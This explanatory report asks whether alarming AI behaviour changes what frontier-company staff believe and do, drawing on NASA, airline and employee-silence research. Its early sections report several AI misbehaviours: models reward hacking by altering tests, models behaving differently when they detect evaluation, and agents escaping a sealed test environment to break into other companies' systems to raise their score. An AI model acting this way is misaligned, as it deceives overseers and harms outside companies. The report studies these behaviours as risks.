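# How alarming AI behaviour changes the views of AI company staff, and whether that changes company safety practice

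## What does it mean for AI company staff to be alarmed by a model?

In November 2026, people close to the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful new models. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted to stop training new models altogether (Mills, *AI employees sound alarm*, 2026). It is unclear whether seeing a model misbehave changes what employees believe, whether they then speak up or leave, and whether the company becomes more careful as a result.

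Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general AI models. Their employees work with a new model before anybody outside can, so they are usually the first to find out that something is wrong with it, and for a while they may be the only ones who know. Alarming behaviour is anything a model does, or proves able to do, that makes the people working on it doubt that it is safe. A company's safety practice is what it does about risk: testing, security, decisions to release or pause, written rules, and the staff it assigns to them. Much of the vocabulary for describing how staff alarm does or doesn't lead to changes in practice comes from research on hospitals and other workplaces, where scholars have long studied when employees report a danger and when they keep it to themselves.

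### How a model comes to alarm its makers

A company first trains a model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing and code. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model most of its general ability. The company then trains it further, largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. Mills named this method as one cause of both the recent gains and the worry about them. The model learns whatever earns rewards, including methods the designers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a coding model might alter the test that checks its program instead of fixing the program. More capable models find more of these unintended ways to earn rewards, some of which bypass safety guardrails.

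Before a company releases a model, staff run evaluations, which are set tasks that measure what the model can do and how it behaves when it has a chance to cheat or deceive. Employees also use the model for their own work, which can expose problems the evaluations miss. In 2026, during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, OpenAI observed failures that its pre-release tests had not captured and paused access, according to the company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

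Another weakness of evaluations is that some models can tell a test from real use and behave differently in each, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness. Jacob Coxon, who did pretraining research at OpenAI and then at Anthropic until he resigned in September 2026, said that evaluation awareness came up daily in his work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat*. Because models may behave differently in tests, good results reassure staff less, though bad ones still alarm them. Staff can also become alarmed without any incident if they lose confidence in the tests.

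Sometimes the alarming behaviour affects systems outside the test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents, AI systems that carry out many steps on their own, had escaped a sealed test environment and reached the internet. There they broke into the systems of Hugging Face and Modal Labs, and perhaps of other companies, to raise their score on a security evaluation. On that account, this was reward hacking that harmed real companies. It also comes close to a near miss, an event that could have ended in disaster but did not, partly by luck. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reported that Coxon counted such attacks among the "warning shots". Applying that label requires judging how much worse things might have gone, and two people who watched the same event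 can disagree about that.

### From a sight to a change in practice

For an alarming sight to make a company safer by way of its staff, five things have to happen:

1. Staff see a model do something alarming, or learn that it can.
2. Their estimate of the danger changes.
3. Their view of what the company should do changes.
4. They act, by voice, exit or silence.
5. The company changes its safety practice because of what they did.

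It is easiest to establish the first of these, that staff saw something. The evidence can be incident reports, test logs or testimony from people who were present. OpenAI's account of its long-running model is this kind of evidence. It also documents a change in practice, since the company built new tests and monitoring before restoring limited access. But the account doesn't show whether frightened employees demanded the pause or managers followed a routine.

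Showing that someone's estimate of the danger has changed requires estimates from before and after, and usually there is only one. International Business Times reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the work of making models reliably pursue what their designers want) at Anthropic, replied publicly to Coxon that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. That figure alone doesn't show whether anything he saw at work had raised his estimate.

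The comments on *Pacing the Frontier* are somewhat better evidence. In this July 2026 statement, employees of rival AI companies asked the US government to help build ways to slow AI development. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the signatures and comments. Matthew Rahtz, a research engineer at Google, wrote that the recent pace had shocked him even after three years of working on capability evaluations. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist there, wrote that progress kept surprising her however often she updated her predictions. Both describe, from memory, a change in their own views, and both attribute it to the speed of progress, not to any one model's misbehaviour.

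A confidential staff survey, repeated before and after an incident, would be stronger evidence. xAI's safety framework provides for employee surveys, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored several companies' written safety rules, noted that this was unique to xAI. But xAI's intended questions concern topics like capability gains and benchmark results, so even good answers would reveal little about fear. Another difficulty is that some safety staff took the job because they already expected danger, so a frightening test may only confirm what they thought.

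A person can also grow more afraid and still want the company to carry on as before. Coxon described Anthropic's people as understanding the stakes but believing that no one else will act responsibly, so they must build the technology themselves. Others support being able to slow down without being alarmed yet. Jeremy Hadfield, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, signed *Pacing the Frontier* but wrote, in a comment that akrolsmir copied, that he did not think the current pace was dangerous yet and wanted the option of slowing down. A signature is therefore weak evidence of fear. It is not much better as evidence of what people want from their own employer, because the signers accepted that no single company could realistically slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure", as Axios reported. A preference about a particular decision inside the company, such as delaying a release,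 would be much better evidence.

Alarmed staff may respond with voice or exit. *Towards an integration of employee voice and silence* (Nechanska, Hughes and Dundon, 2018) traces much of the study of employee voice back to the economist Albert Hirschman, who in 1970 described voice as an attempt to change an objectionable state of affairs. Exit, his alternative, means leaving, with or without a public explanation. This report uses "voice" to mean raising a concern with, or proposing a change to, people who could act on it. Researchers often use narrower definitions, such as that of the management scholar Elizabeth Morrison, which *Investigating voice in action teams* describes as a strong influence on later work. She limits voice to informal communication that an employee chooses to make in the hope of improvement. Her later review counts only upward communication and leaves out whistleblowing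 to outsiders, according to The Field Guide's *Employee Voice and Silence*. That excludes an open letter to Washington, so findings about employees who speak to their managers may not apply well to the public statements that have made news in AI.

Whistleblowing means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. In AI, it can be hard to say what counts as wrongdoing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy may create a clear risk without breaking any existing law.

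Silence means knowingly withholding a concern. It leaves no public trace, and a shortage of complaints does not prove it, because an employee who rarely speaks may have nothing to say, as *Reading the Wind* explains. Employees may withhold a concern out of fear or because they expect no result. *I feel I have no voice*, a paper on hospital doctors in Ireland, distinguishes these two motives. Fear has less influence in teams with psychological safety, the shared belief that raising a problem will not bring punishment. *Breaking the silence* notes that people tend to withhold what they know where this belief is missing.

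A person can speak up and hold back at the same time. *An integrative systematic review of employee silence and voice in healthcare* (Lainidi, Kheddache Jendeby and colleagues, 2023), which covers 76 studies of health workers, makes this point about staff who offer a neutral remark in place of the complaint they have in mind. Coxon claims that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private, which would be similar if he is right. People can also both speak up and leave. Coxon's name was on *Pacing the Frontier* in July, and he had left by the second week of September.

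Showing that staff caused a change in safety practice requires a dated change, testimony or documents linking it to what staff did, and a reason to rule out other possible causes, including the incident itself, governments, customers and rivals. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security. Worried employees may have pressed for that delay, or the security team may have planned it anyway. Sometimes the alarmed person is in charge. According to Axios, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the Hugging Face break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it forced the company to pause its training. A company can evidently become more cautious after a scare without employees having to persuade it.

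### Who the staff are and what they can see

The copy of *Pacing the Frontier* that akrolsmir made on 28 July gives a rough idea of who is willing to speak. It has 1,134 signers, including 533 at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. A day later, Nolan (2026) reported more than 1,200 signers, including senior executives, in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signers volunteered and are a minority of staff. Anthropic's signers equal about a tenth of the 5,300 people it employed two months later, according to the share-sale filing cited in International Business Times' *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. In *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 people withheld their names, although Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed openly. Some may only have wanted privacy.

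Safety researchers see misbehaviour earliest and in most detail, because they run the tests that look for it and study how models work internally. They also see how stretched their teams are. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote in a comment on the statement that safety teams have to sprint every few months to head off new risks. Safety researchers' alarm is well informed, but it is also unsurprising, because their job is to find failures.

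Capability researchers, who make the models stronger, see how fast each one improves and how much of their work it takes over. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote that the models do more of that work every month, from optimising code to designing experiments. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, wrote that he felt quite afraid of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown. Alarm from this group, which included Coxon, deserves some extra weight because their careers depend on progress.

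Product engineers, who build the applications that customers use, see how a model behaves in ordinary work, often after the company has decided to release it. They may hear of a frightening test only from colleagues or a company announcement. The recruiter and the account executive who signed *Pacing the Frontier* are probably even more likely to learn of such tests secondhand. But OpenAI's long-running model caused trouble in everyday internal use, so the first person to see alarming behaviour need not be a safety specialist.

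Executives mostly see summaries. They also know things about investors, rivals' progress and talks with governments that researchers may not, and they can order a pause. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. That may be true, or the executives may have read the same evidence and weighed it against other pressures.

### Money, secrecy and mission

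Equity can affect what employees do about an alarming model. Many hold shares or options that vest (become theirs) only after they have stayed for a set time, which gives a worried employee a reason to wait. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic's outstanding options were worth about $98 billion more than it would cost to exercise them, International Business Times reported, though how this divides among employees is not public. Equity may also make it harder to raise concerns among colleagues. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns of self-censorship where releases or a rising company valuation act as a collective reward. Coxon resigned after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Giving up that money is decent evidence that he meant what he said,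 though not that he was right. He kept stock in OpenAI, which he criticised at the same time, NDTV noted.

Confidentiality agreements limit what staff can reveal. Employees may fear breaking one even when they talk to an outside reviewer the company invited, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. Outsiders therefore learn mostly from what companies publish, what anonymous sources tell reporters and what former staff risk saying. All three probably over-represent dramatic cases.

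Belief in the company's mission is harder to measure, and it can make staff more or less willing to raise concerns. A person who joined to make AI safe may feel obliged to object. But Lainidi and colleagues report that inquiries into failures of medical care have found that professionals with a strong sense of calling often stay silent on critical questions of patient safety. Applying this to AI companies is a guess, though a plausible one. Someone who thinks the world is safer if their company wins has a moral reason, on top of any financial one, to play down a bad sign.

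### Alarm at a model and alarm at conduct

Many of the best-known disputes between AI companies and their staff were not about a model's behaviour. In 2026 hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter urging limits on military uses of AI and objecting to government pressure on the companies to give up ethical limits (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). A year earlier Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting the history of its approach to safety. He complained that a new company post leaned towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). A 2024 open letter in which current and former employees of several companies claimed a "right to warn" the public about advanced AI was about what staff may disclose.

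A simple way to tell alarm at a model from other complaints is to ask whether staff would still object if the model had behaved perfectly. They would still be angry about a broken promise. They would also still oppose a military contract, perhaps more strongly, because a reliable model is more useful to an army. But they would no longer worry about a model cheating on its tests. Alarm at a model also includes alarm at what it proves able to do, even when it does exactly as it is told. For example, it might find security flaws that nobody had noticed for years.

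Coxon was frightened by where the race between AI companies would lead. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. He was also uneasy about how hard the models had become to monitor, a problem he had met in his own work. But he told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction, and he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. Most of his argument was about the companies, so his resignation is not clear proof that alarming models drive researchers out.

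The two kinds of alarm also reinforce each other. Employees who told Mills about the unreleased models feared that executives would choose profit over safety. That fear can come from seeing something frightening, reporting it and finding the response too small. But someone who already distrusted the company might read the same test result as worse than it was. Distinguishing these cases requires a record of what the person thought of the company before the model did anything alarming.

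## Does seeing a danger that did no great harm make people more careful?

In laboratory experiments, near misses often make people bolder. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager. The manager's mission succeeded in one version, failed in another, and escaped failure only by chance in a third. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one and judged only the failed manager differently. The NASA participants made the same judgement as the students, despite their experience of working around spacecraft. Both groups seem to have judged the manager by how the mission ended, not by the decisions behind it.

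In follow-up experiments, Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same data about failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about past near misses. In some of the experiments, students ran the daily operations of a simulated vehicle for payoffs. The group that read about near misses chose the riskier option more often. They felt safer, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley call this feeling perceived risk and distinguish it from calculated, statistical risk. They speculate that the feeling comes from association and the estimate from following rules. If they are right, a company that surveyed its staff on the probability of a disaster could get the same answers before and after a near miss, even though staff had become more willing to take chances.

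The effect depends on how people interpret the event. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, tested people with varying levels of expertise on scenarios about evacuating a house before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People who interpreted a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the next danger and took fewer precautions. People who interpreted it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls these "resilient" and "vulnerable" near misses, respectively. If trees happen to stop a mudslide short of a house, the owner can conclude either that the house is safe or that only the trees saved it.

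Most of this evidence comes from questions about imagined situations, and people's answers do not always match their real behaviour. Dillon cites a study of two hurricanes in 1996. Many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which then struck North Carolina instead. The researchers expected that these people might ignore the warnings for Hurricane Fran soon afterwards, but found no such "cry wolf" effect. Dillon also notes that researchers still need to find out which interpretation a group adopts when some members see a near miss as proof of strength and others see it as proof of weakness, a question that matters for companies.

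### An illustration: one escape in 100 test runs

A calculation with invented numbers shows how far apart two people's views can end up after the same event. Suppose staff at an AI company think there is a 90 per cent chance that a model escapes its sealed test environment in 1 of every 1,000 runs and a 10 per cent chance that it escapes in 1 of every 50. They then run 100 tests and see one escape, which does no damage.

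If the true rate is *p*, and the runs are independent, the probability of exactly one escape in 100 runs is 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*)^99. That comes to about 0.091 for the 1-in-1,000 rate and 0.271 for the 1-in-50 rate. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in light of evidence, multiplies each figure by the chance that staff gave it beforehand:

- 1 in 1,000: 0.9 × 0.091 = 0.082
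- 1 in 50: 0.1 × 0.271 = 0.027

The probability of the 1-in-50 escape rate is now 0.027 / 0.109, or about 25 per cent, so staff should be two and a half times as confident as before that the model escapes often.

A colleague might note that nothing bad came of the escape and record 100 successes in 100 runs. The probability of that record is 0.999^100, or 0.905, if the failure rate is 1 in 1,000, and 0.98^100, or 0.133, if it is 1 in 50. The same method then cuts the probability of the 1-in-50 rate from 10 per cent to under 2 per cent.

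| | Chance that the rate is 1 in 50 | Expected escapes per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tests | 10% | 2.9 |
| Counting the escape | 25% | 5.7 |
| Counting it as a success | 1.6% | 1.3 |

The colleague's arithmetic is correct, but the record contains an error that would be hard to spot in a report that gave only the number of runs without damage. Barr (2010) raised this problem for spaceflight, where analysts often estimate reliability from a list of launches marked pass or fail. On such a list, a programme with several near misses can look more reliable than a consistently healthy one with a single unusual failure.

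A harmless escape is partly good news, because it is evidence that escapes tend to do no damage. Suppose staff initially considered every probability from 0 to 100 per cent that an escape does damage equally likely, which gives an average of one half. One harmless escape should lower that average to one third. But the expected number of escapes has doubled, so the expected number of damaging ones still rises, from about 1.5 to 1.9 per 1,000 runs. If staff had already known the escape rate precisely, the harmless escape should have reassured them.

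With these starting beliefs, a single escape should increase concern only if it happens within about 157 runs. One escape in 1,000 runs would come close to proving the lower rate. An employee who hears that a model escaped, but not how many times the company tested it, can't tell whether to worry more or less.

### How NASA came to accept damaged boosters

The sociologist Diane Vaughan uses the term "normalisation of deviance" for how a group comes to accept a warning sign as normal because nothing bad has followed it yet. She developed the idea by studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which killed seven astronauts on 28 January 1986. Her evidence included interviews and more than 200,000 documents from NASA and its contractors, which let her follow decisions about the shuttle's booster rockets from 1977 onwards. She summarises the argument in *Rational Choice, Situated Action,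 and the Social Control of Organizations*.

O-rings sealed the joints between sections of each space shuttle booster. On the second shuttle flight, hot gas burned past one of these seals, according to The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger, lingering guilt and lessons learned*. Engineers had not predicted this damage and at first treated it as an increased risk. They then found a cause that seemed particular to that flight and fixed it. Tests and calculations convinced them that the joint could tolerate the damage, so they classified the boosters as an "Acceptable Risk" and recommended flying again. The next missions often came back without such damage, which seemed to confirm that the fix had worked. When damage reappeared, engineers judged it against their already widened limits for acceptable damage, then widened those limits slightly more.

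Each decision looked reasonable to the people making it. They expected a new, reusable vehicle to come back with problems, so a problem alone didn't alarm them. Vaughan's *System Effects* describes how the pattern of damage made the warnings harder to interpret. A damaged flight followed by an undamaged one gave a mixed signal. An unusually bad incident could seem too odd to happen again. When damage happened often, engineers began to see it as a normal part of how the vehicle worked.

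Vaughan gives two further reasons why nobody broke the pattern. First, NASA had promised Congress a shuttle that would pay much of its own way by flying often, and concern about cost and schedule discouraged engineers from stopping flights for lengthy tests. Following every rule also reassured them that their judgement was sound. Second, the organisation's structure kept outsiders from understanding the problem even though nobody was hiding it, which Vaughan calls structural secrecy. The shuttle had 60 million parts, and although senior reviewers could question what the booster team presented, they depended on that team for the analysis.

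The night before the Challenger launch, 34 people at three sites discussed a forecast of unprecedented cold by teleconference. The contractor's engineers recommended against launching, but NASA managers found errors in the engineers' charts and challenged them harshly. The contractor's staff then left the call to talk privately, and its administrators overruled the engineers. People at the other sites did not learn that the engineers still objected. All but one of those engineers expected more damage but no catastrophe, and the one who feared a catastrophe said nothing on the call. After the accident, two investigators plotted temperature against booster damage for every launch and found a clear link, using data the booster team already had but had never plotted this way.

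### Did everyone at NASA stop worrying?

Vaughan argues that the managers broke no rules, meant no harm and expected the launch to succeed, so the disaster was a mistake and not misconduct. She rejects the usual earlier explanation, that managers understood the danger and launched anyway to protect the schedule. The main difficulty for her account is that some people closest to the boosters had not come to accept the damage. According to The Public's Radio, the contractor, Morton Thiokol, had a special task force working full time on the O-rings. Six months before the accident, one of its members, Roger Boisjoly, warned in a memo of "a catastrophe of the highest order" if nobody fixed them.

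Vaughan acknowledges that shared beliefs can coexist with unsettled disputes, and that the booster team's doubt and anxiety were growing. This suggests that her theory explains NASA's official position better than what each engineer believed. An organisation can come to treat a danger as normal while some of its staff become more frightened. Anyone studying AI companies would therefore need evidence about both the company's position and its staff's beliefs.

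Vaughan's argument also rests on a case that she chose because it ended in disaster. Such a study can show how people came to accept a flaw, but not how often organisations accept flaws that never cause harm, or how often they catch the dangerous ones. NASA did stop flights to fix problems it considered a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct to the main engine, but it kept flying with ambiguous ones. Vaughan concedes the usual limits of generalising from one case, although she argues that research on other organisations shows the same process.

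### From Challenger to Columbia

On 1 February 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, because foam from the external fuel tank had struck its wing during launch. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) reported that foam had hit the orbiter on at least seven earlier launches without causing disaster. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that foam had come off one part of the tank on 10 per cent of the flights for which there was visible evidence. The board found it hard to understand how NASA could have missed such a trend after Challenger.

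NASA had changed a great deal after 1986. It reviewed its list of critical parts, began recording every anomaly so that engineers could follow trends, brought astronauts into launch decisions, and hired more safety staff. Then budgets shrank, NASA cut safety staff again and passed more of the work to contractors, and the trend analysis deteriorated. Safe flights helped to justify the cuts, since they made the shuttle look like a proven vehicle that needed less checking. Vaughan describes a common pattern in which attention surges after a mishap and then fades as daily work takes over. But she says it is impossible to know how much of NASA's decline this explains, because decisions by the White House and Congress also undid some of the changes.

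The commission that investigated Challenger asked for a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over safety across the agency. NASA created the office, but the safety teams at its centres still depended for money on the programmes they were checking. The loss of Columbia shows that sincere reform after seven deaths can erode within 17 years, though some of the other changes may have prevented accidents that nobody will ever know about, as Vaughan notes.

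Leaders can make staff more likely to recognise a near miss. A study led by Dillon, *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events*, used a database of anomaly reports from unmanned NASA missions, which BYU News dates to 1989–2010. Staff reported more near misses when NASA's leaders emphasised safety over other goals and when a project's stakes were higher. Each factor increased reporting on its own, and the two reinforced each other. The space shuttle Columbia flew during a period of low reporting. Laboratory experiments supported the link, which helps because a rise in reports alone could mean that more things had gone wrong.

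*Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects* (Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers, 2014) reports three studies in which subtle prompts about accountability, the importance of the project and caution towards risk led MBA students and NASA managers and contractors to examine near misses more critically. This is encouraging because such messages are easy to send, but people who examine an event more critically may still not delay a launch. Peter Madsen, who worked on the NASA database study, told BYU News that leaders have to back up what they say, because employees are good at noticing what managers really value.

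### Do organisations learn more when something actually breaks?

Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to learn?*, studied orbital rocket launches around the world from 1957 to 2004. Launch organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and what they learned from failures faded more slowly. According to *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, the main result was that an organisation's launches became more likely to succeed as its past failures accumulated. Because the study covers real decisions with expensive consequences, it is better evidence about organisations than laboratory studies are.

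The launch record is a limited guide to scares, though. An explosion is hard to hide or explain away, but a rocket that reaches orbit with a damaged part may simply count as a success. The record can't show how much organisations learn from near misses unless someone separates them from clean flights. It may also be skewed towards programmes that recovered, if governments and companies close those that fail too often. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* also contrasts studies of historical records, which mostly find that organisations learn from failure, with interviews and fieldwork, which make almost any such learning look surprising.

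Airlines offer a closer comparison, because accidents are rare and near misses are common. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) studied whether US airlines could keep improving when the risk had fallen to 0.003 deaths per 100 million passengers. Airlines became safer after their own accidents and after other airlines' accidents, according to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016). They became safer after near misses only when there were obvious signs of major risk. Madsen said that airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry does, but he worried that those they consider benign "might be slipping through the cracks". If airlines do miss some of these, a younger industry probably misses more.

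### Three predictions for AI companies

This research supports three predictions about what happens inside an AI company after a model does something alarming. One is lasting caution, which is most plausible when the event does visible damage, as launch failures do, or when staff agree that a disaster almost happened. Airlines' response to one another's accidents suggests that an incident at one AI company could make its rivals more careful too. If the caution lasts, new safeguards should still be in place a year or two later, after several quiet months and through the next difficult release.

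The second prediction is a short spike in caution, in which the company pauses work, adds monitoring and gives the safety team more people and authority, then loosens these measures as deadlines return. NASA's safety programme followed this pattern after Challenger, though it took years to lose its gains. The decline could be faster at AI companies because they release models much more often than NASA launched shuttles, but this is a guess. An announcement made a month after an incident can't show whether the caution will last, because a spike and a lasting change begin the same way. Better evidence would be whether the safety team kept its budget and could still stop a release without permission from the people responsible for shipping it.

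The third is habituation, where each harmless incident makes the next one easier to accept. AI companies have some of the conditions that Vaughan described. Their models are new and often behave in unexpected ways, so engineers expect problems. A team can usually find a specific cause for an incident, fix it and move on to a new model, much as the booster engineers treated each damaged joint as a separate case. Newcomers learn what counts as normal from the people already there. Resignations can have a similar effect, because if the most worried employees leave, those who remain will be calmer on average even if nobody has changed their mind.

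But AI companies, unlike shuttle engineers, can repeat a test thousands of times at little cost and count every escape, whether or not it did harm. This would give them the escape rate that staff in the illustration lacked. A company that kept such a count could notice if it was accepting behaviour that would have stopped a release a year earlier.

The airline findings suggest that an escape into other firms' systems, like the Hugging Face break-in, is more likely to cause lasting caution than a model quietly cheating on a coding test. Staff are most likely to get used to the quiet cheating, which they may see every week. Comparing how a company responds to similar incidents over time would help to tell the predictions apart. A company that stops work sooner when a behaviour recurs has become more careful, while one that needs a worse incident each time before it stops is getting used to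 the danger.

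## Why do some worried employees speak up while others keep quiet?

Research on silence at work suggests that whether worried employees speak up depends mainly on whether they think it is safe and whether they think it will do any good. Many decide not to tell anyone, so a company can count every time an AI escapes from its test environments and still not know what its staff think about it.

### Fear and futility

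Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees from industries such as consulting, finance and pharmaceuticals. All but six recalled an important issue they had felt unable to raise with their bosses, and only about half felt generally comfortable speaking up. The most common reason for silence was fear of damaging their reputation and relationships they valued. The belief that speaking up would change nothing was the third most common, according to NYU Stern's *Professor Frances Milliken and Professor Elizabeth Morrison's joint research on employee silence*.

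In the survey behind *I feel I have no voice*, 200 hospital doctors in Ireland explained why they would not raise concerns about their working conditions. Of these, 140 thought it would achieve nothing and 78 feared the consequences, including 18 who gave both reasons. One intern compared complaining about the health service's lack of resources to complaining about global warming. A doctor's immediate boss could not fix a national shortage of money, whereas many of the 40 interviewees were keeping quiet about a colleague or manager someone higher up could have dealt with. Fear probably matters most when the listener has the power to act, and futility when nobody the employee can reach has that power.

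A rough formula helps to separate fear of punishment from doubt that speaking up will work. Suppose an employee thinks that speaking up has a probability *p* of changing the company's decision, and values that change at *B*. They also think it has a probability *q* of bringing a punishment that would do them harm *C*. If they weighed only these things, they would speak up when *p* × *B* was greater than *q* × *C*. Kinder managers reduce *q*, but this makes no difference if *p* is zero. Somebody who believes that a model could kill a great many people should speak up even if *p* is tiny, because *B* is enormous. If they stay silent, it may be because they alone would be punished while everyone would share the benefit, so they would rather a colleague spoke up.

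Employees rarely know *p* or *q*, so they guess from what happens to other people. *Organizational silence* (Morrison and Milliken, 2000) gave that name to the widespread withholding of information about possible problems. It blames much of this silence on managers who dislike bad news, think they know best and see agreement as a sign that the organisation is healthy. Such managers seldom ask for opinions and react badly to unwelcome ones, and their staff discuss this with each other and draw conclusions. *Sounds of Silence*, a shorter version of the argument, describes an employee who voices dissent and then misses an expected promotion. Colleagues may decide that the company punishes dissent, even if the two events were unrelated. Employees can therefore overestimate the danger of speaking up.

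*Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) recounts that Google fired the researcher Timnit Gebru while she was trying to publish a paper on the harms of ever larger language models. Google maintained that she had resigned, but even colleagues who had never met her could take her departure as a warning against speaking up.

Psychological safety, an idea popularised by the management scholar Amy Edmondson, concerns *q*. *How Safety Climate Impacts Safety Voice* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2022) surveyed employees and found that those who thought their organisation took safety seriously reported raising more safety concerns. Psychological safety helped to explain the link. This is plausible, but people who are happy with their employer may give high marks to everything. A team can also be comfortable raising problems while believing that nobody will act on them.

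### Who speaks when a plank might break?

Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2019), in *Walking the Plank*, observed people's behaviour directly. They told participants, mostly students, that the study was about creativity. Each participant thought up uses for a wooden plank and four blocks, then helped a research assistant test ideas supposedly left by a previous participant. One idea was to lay the plank across two chairs as a bench. The instructions gave the plank's maximum load as 45 kilograms, less than most adults weigh, and a broken plank lay in the room. The test plank could actually hold at least 125 kilograms. The researchers recorded whether participants objected before anybody sat down.

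In the first experiment, 40 per cent of people who had read the plank's weight limit objected, compared with 20 per cent of a control group who had not. The researchers then used a bendier plank with a lower stated limit, and in the third experiment the assistant walked across it as a footbridge.

| Experiment | Participants | Stated limit | Number who sensed danger | Share of these who said nothing |
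|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting on the plank | 129 (62 saw the limit) | 45 kg | 50 | 58% |
| Assistant sits on the plank | 69 | 42 kg | 28 | 57% |
| Assistant walks on the plank | 75 | 30 kg | 51 | 49% |

In the first experiment, "sensed danger" means that participants' estimates implied that the plank would break. In the other two, it means that they said they felt concerned. The difference matters because, in the second experiment, concern reliably predicted who spoke up, but believing that the plank could break did not. Among those who felt concerned, 43 per cent objected, compared with 20 per cent of the rest. Dillon and Tinsley's near-miss experiments also suggested that people act more on how dangerous something feels than on their estimate of the odds. An AI researcher might sincerely put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent and say nothing because the number doesn't frighten them.

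Some things one would expect to matter made no detectable difference. Participants were about as likely to object whether they or the assistant had to sit on the plank, whether or not the assistant showed signs of reacting badly, and whether or not the assistant seemed to know the weight limit. But the groups were small, so the experiments could easily have missed a moderate effect. In the third experiment, concerned participants who had stayed silent said afterwards that they had worried more about looking like a troublemaker, offending the assistant or making a mistake. They may partly have been justifying their silence to themselves.

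These participants had no job or promotion to lose, and most would probably never see the assistant again, yet about half of the worried ones still let the test go ahead. This is the best reason to doubt that protection from retaliation would be enough to end silence. It is weaker evidence about grave dangers, because the risk here was only a short fall from a plank, and people might speak up more readily if the stakes were higher.

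Those who spoke up did so in very different ways. Some shouted at the assistant to stop, and a few stood in the way. Others asked how heavy the assistant was, or remarked that the bridge should be safe for a child. Noort and colleagues counted all of these as speaking up, but a busy manager might not notice the politer ones.

### Why is silence so hard to measure?

After the second and third experiments, participants said whether they had raised a concern, and about one in five contradicted what the researchers had just seen. In the second experiment, most of the errors were claims to have spoken up by people who hadn't. The third showed only a weak tendency in that direction. According to Noort and colleagues, 76 per cent of academic publications on safety voice rely on reports from employees or their supervisors. Employees' reports of their own silence also depend on people who kept quiet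 being willing to admit it.

Lainidi and colleagues found similar problems in hospital research. The studies they reviewed had 122,009 participants in total, mostly nurses, but used different definitions and had no common theory. Most surveyed staff only once. Some asked staff what they intended to do, and others used answers to a general safety climate survey to measure speaking up. When the same survey measures both climate and speaking up, it is hard to tell whether a good climate encourages people to speak. They concluded that nobody can yet say which way of measuring silence is best.

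The findings are still useful, since interviews, questionnaires and experiments all show that many people keep quiet, but precise percentages deserve little trust. If an AI company asked its staff whether they had reported their worries about a model, the results would probably overstate how many had.

### What do software workers do with ethical concerns?

Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, surveyed 217 software practitioners, including developers, testers, data scientists and project managers, whom they recruited through the paid survey site Prolific. Of these, 123 said that their employer's software raised ethical issues. Only this group answered the main questions about what happened next:

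- 61 per cent felt that their employer valued their opinions on ethical issues.
- 25 per cent could rarely or never intervene when they noticed a problem.
- 19 per cent rarely or never gave their views to more senior colleagues.
- 27 per cent of those who answered a further question said that sharing their views rarely or never influenced the final product.

By these figures, more people lack influence than are afraid to speak up. People who often gave their views also tended to say that their views changed the product. Speaking up more often may lead to more changes, or people may speak up more where they have seen it work. Either way, a company that ignores its staff is likely to hear less from them.

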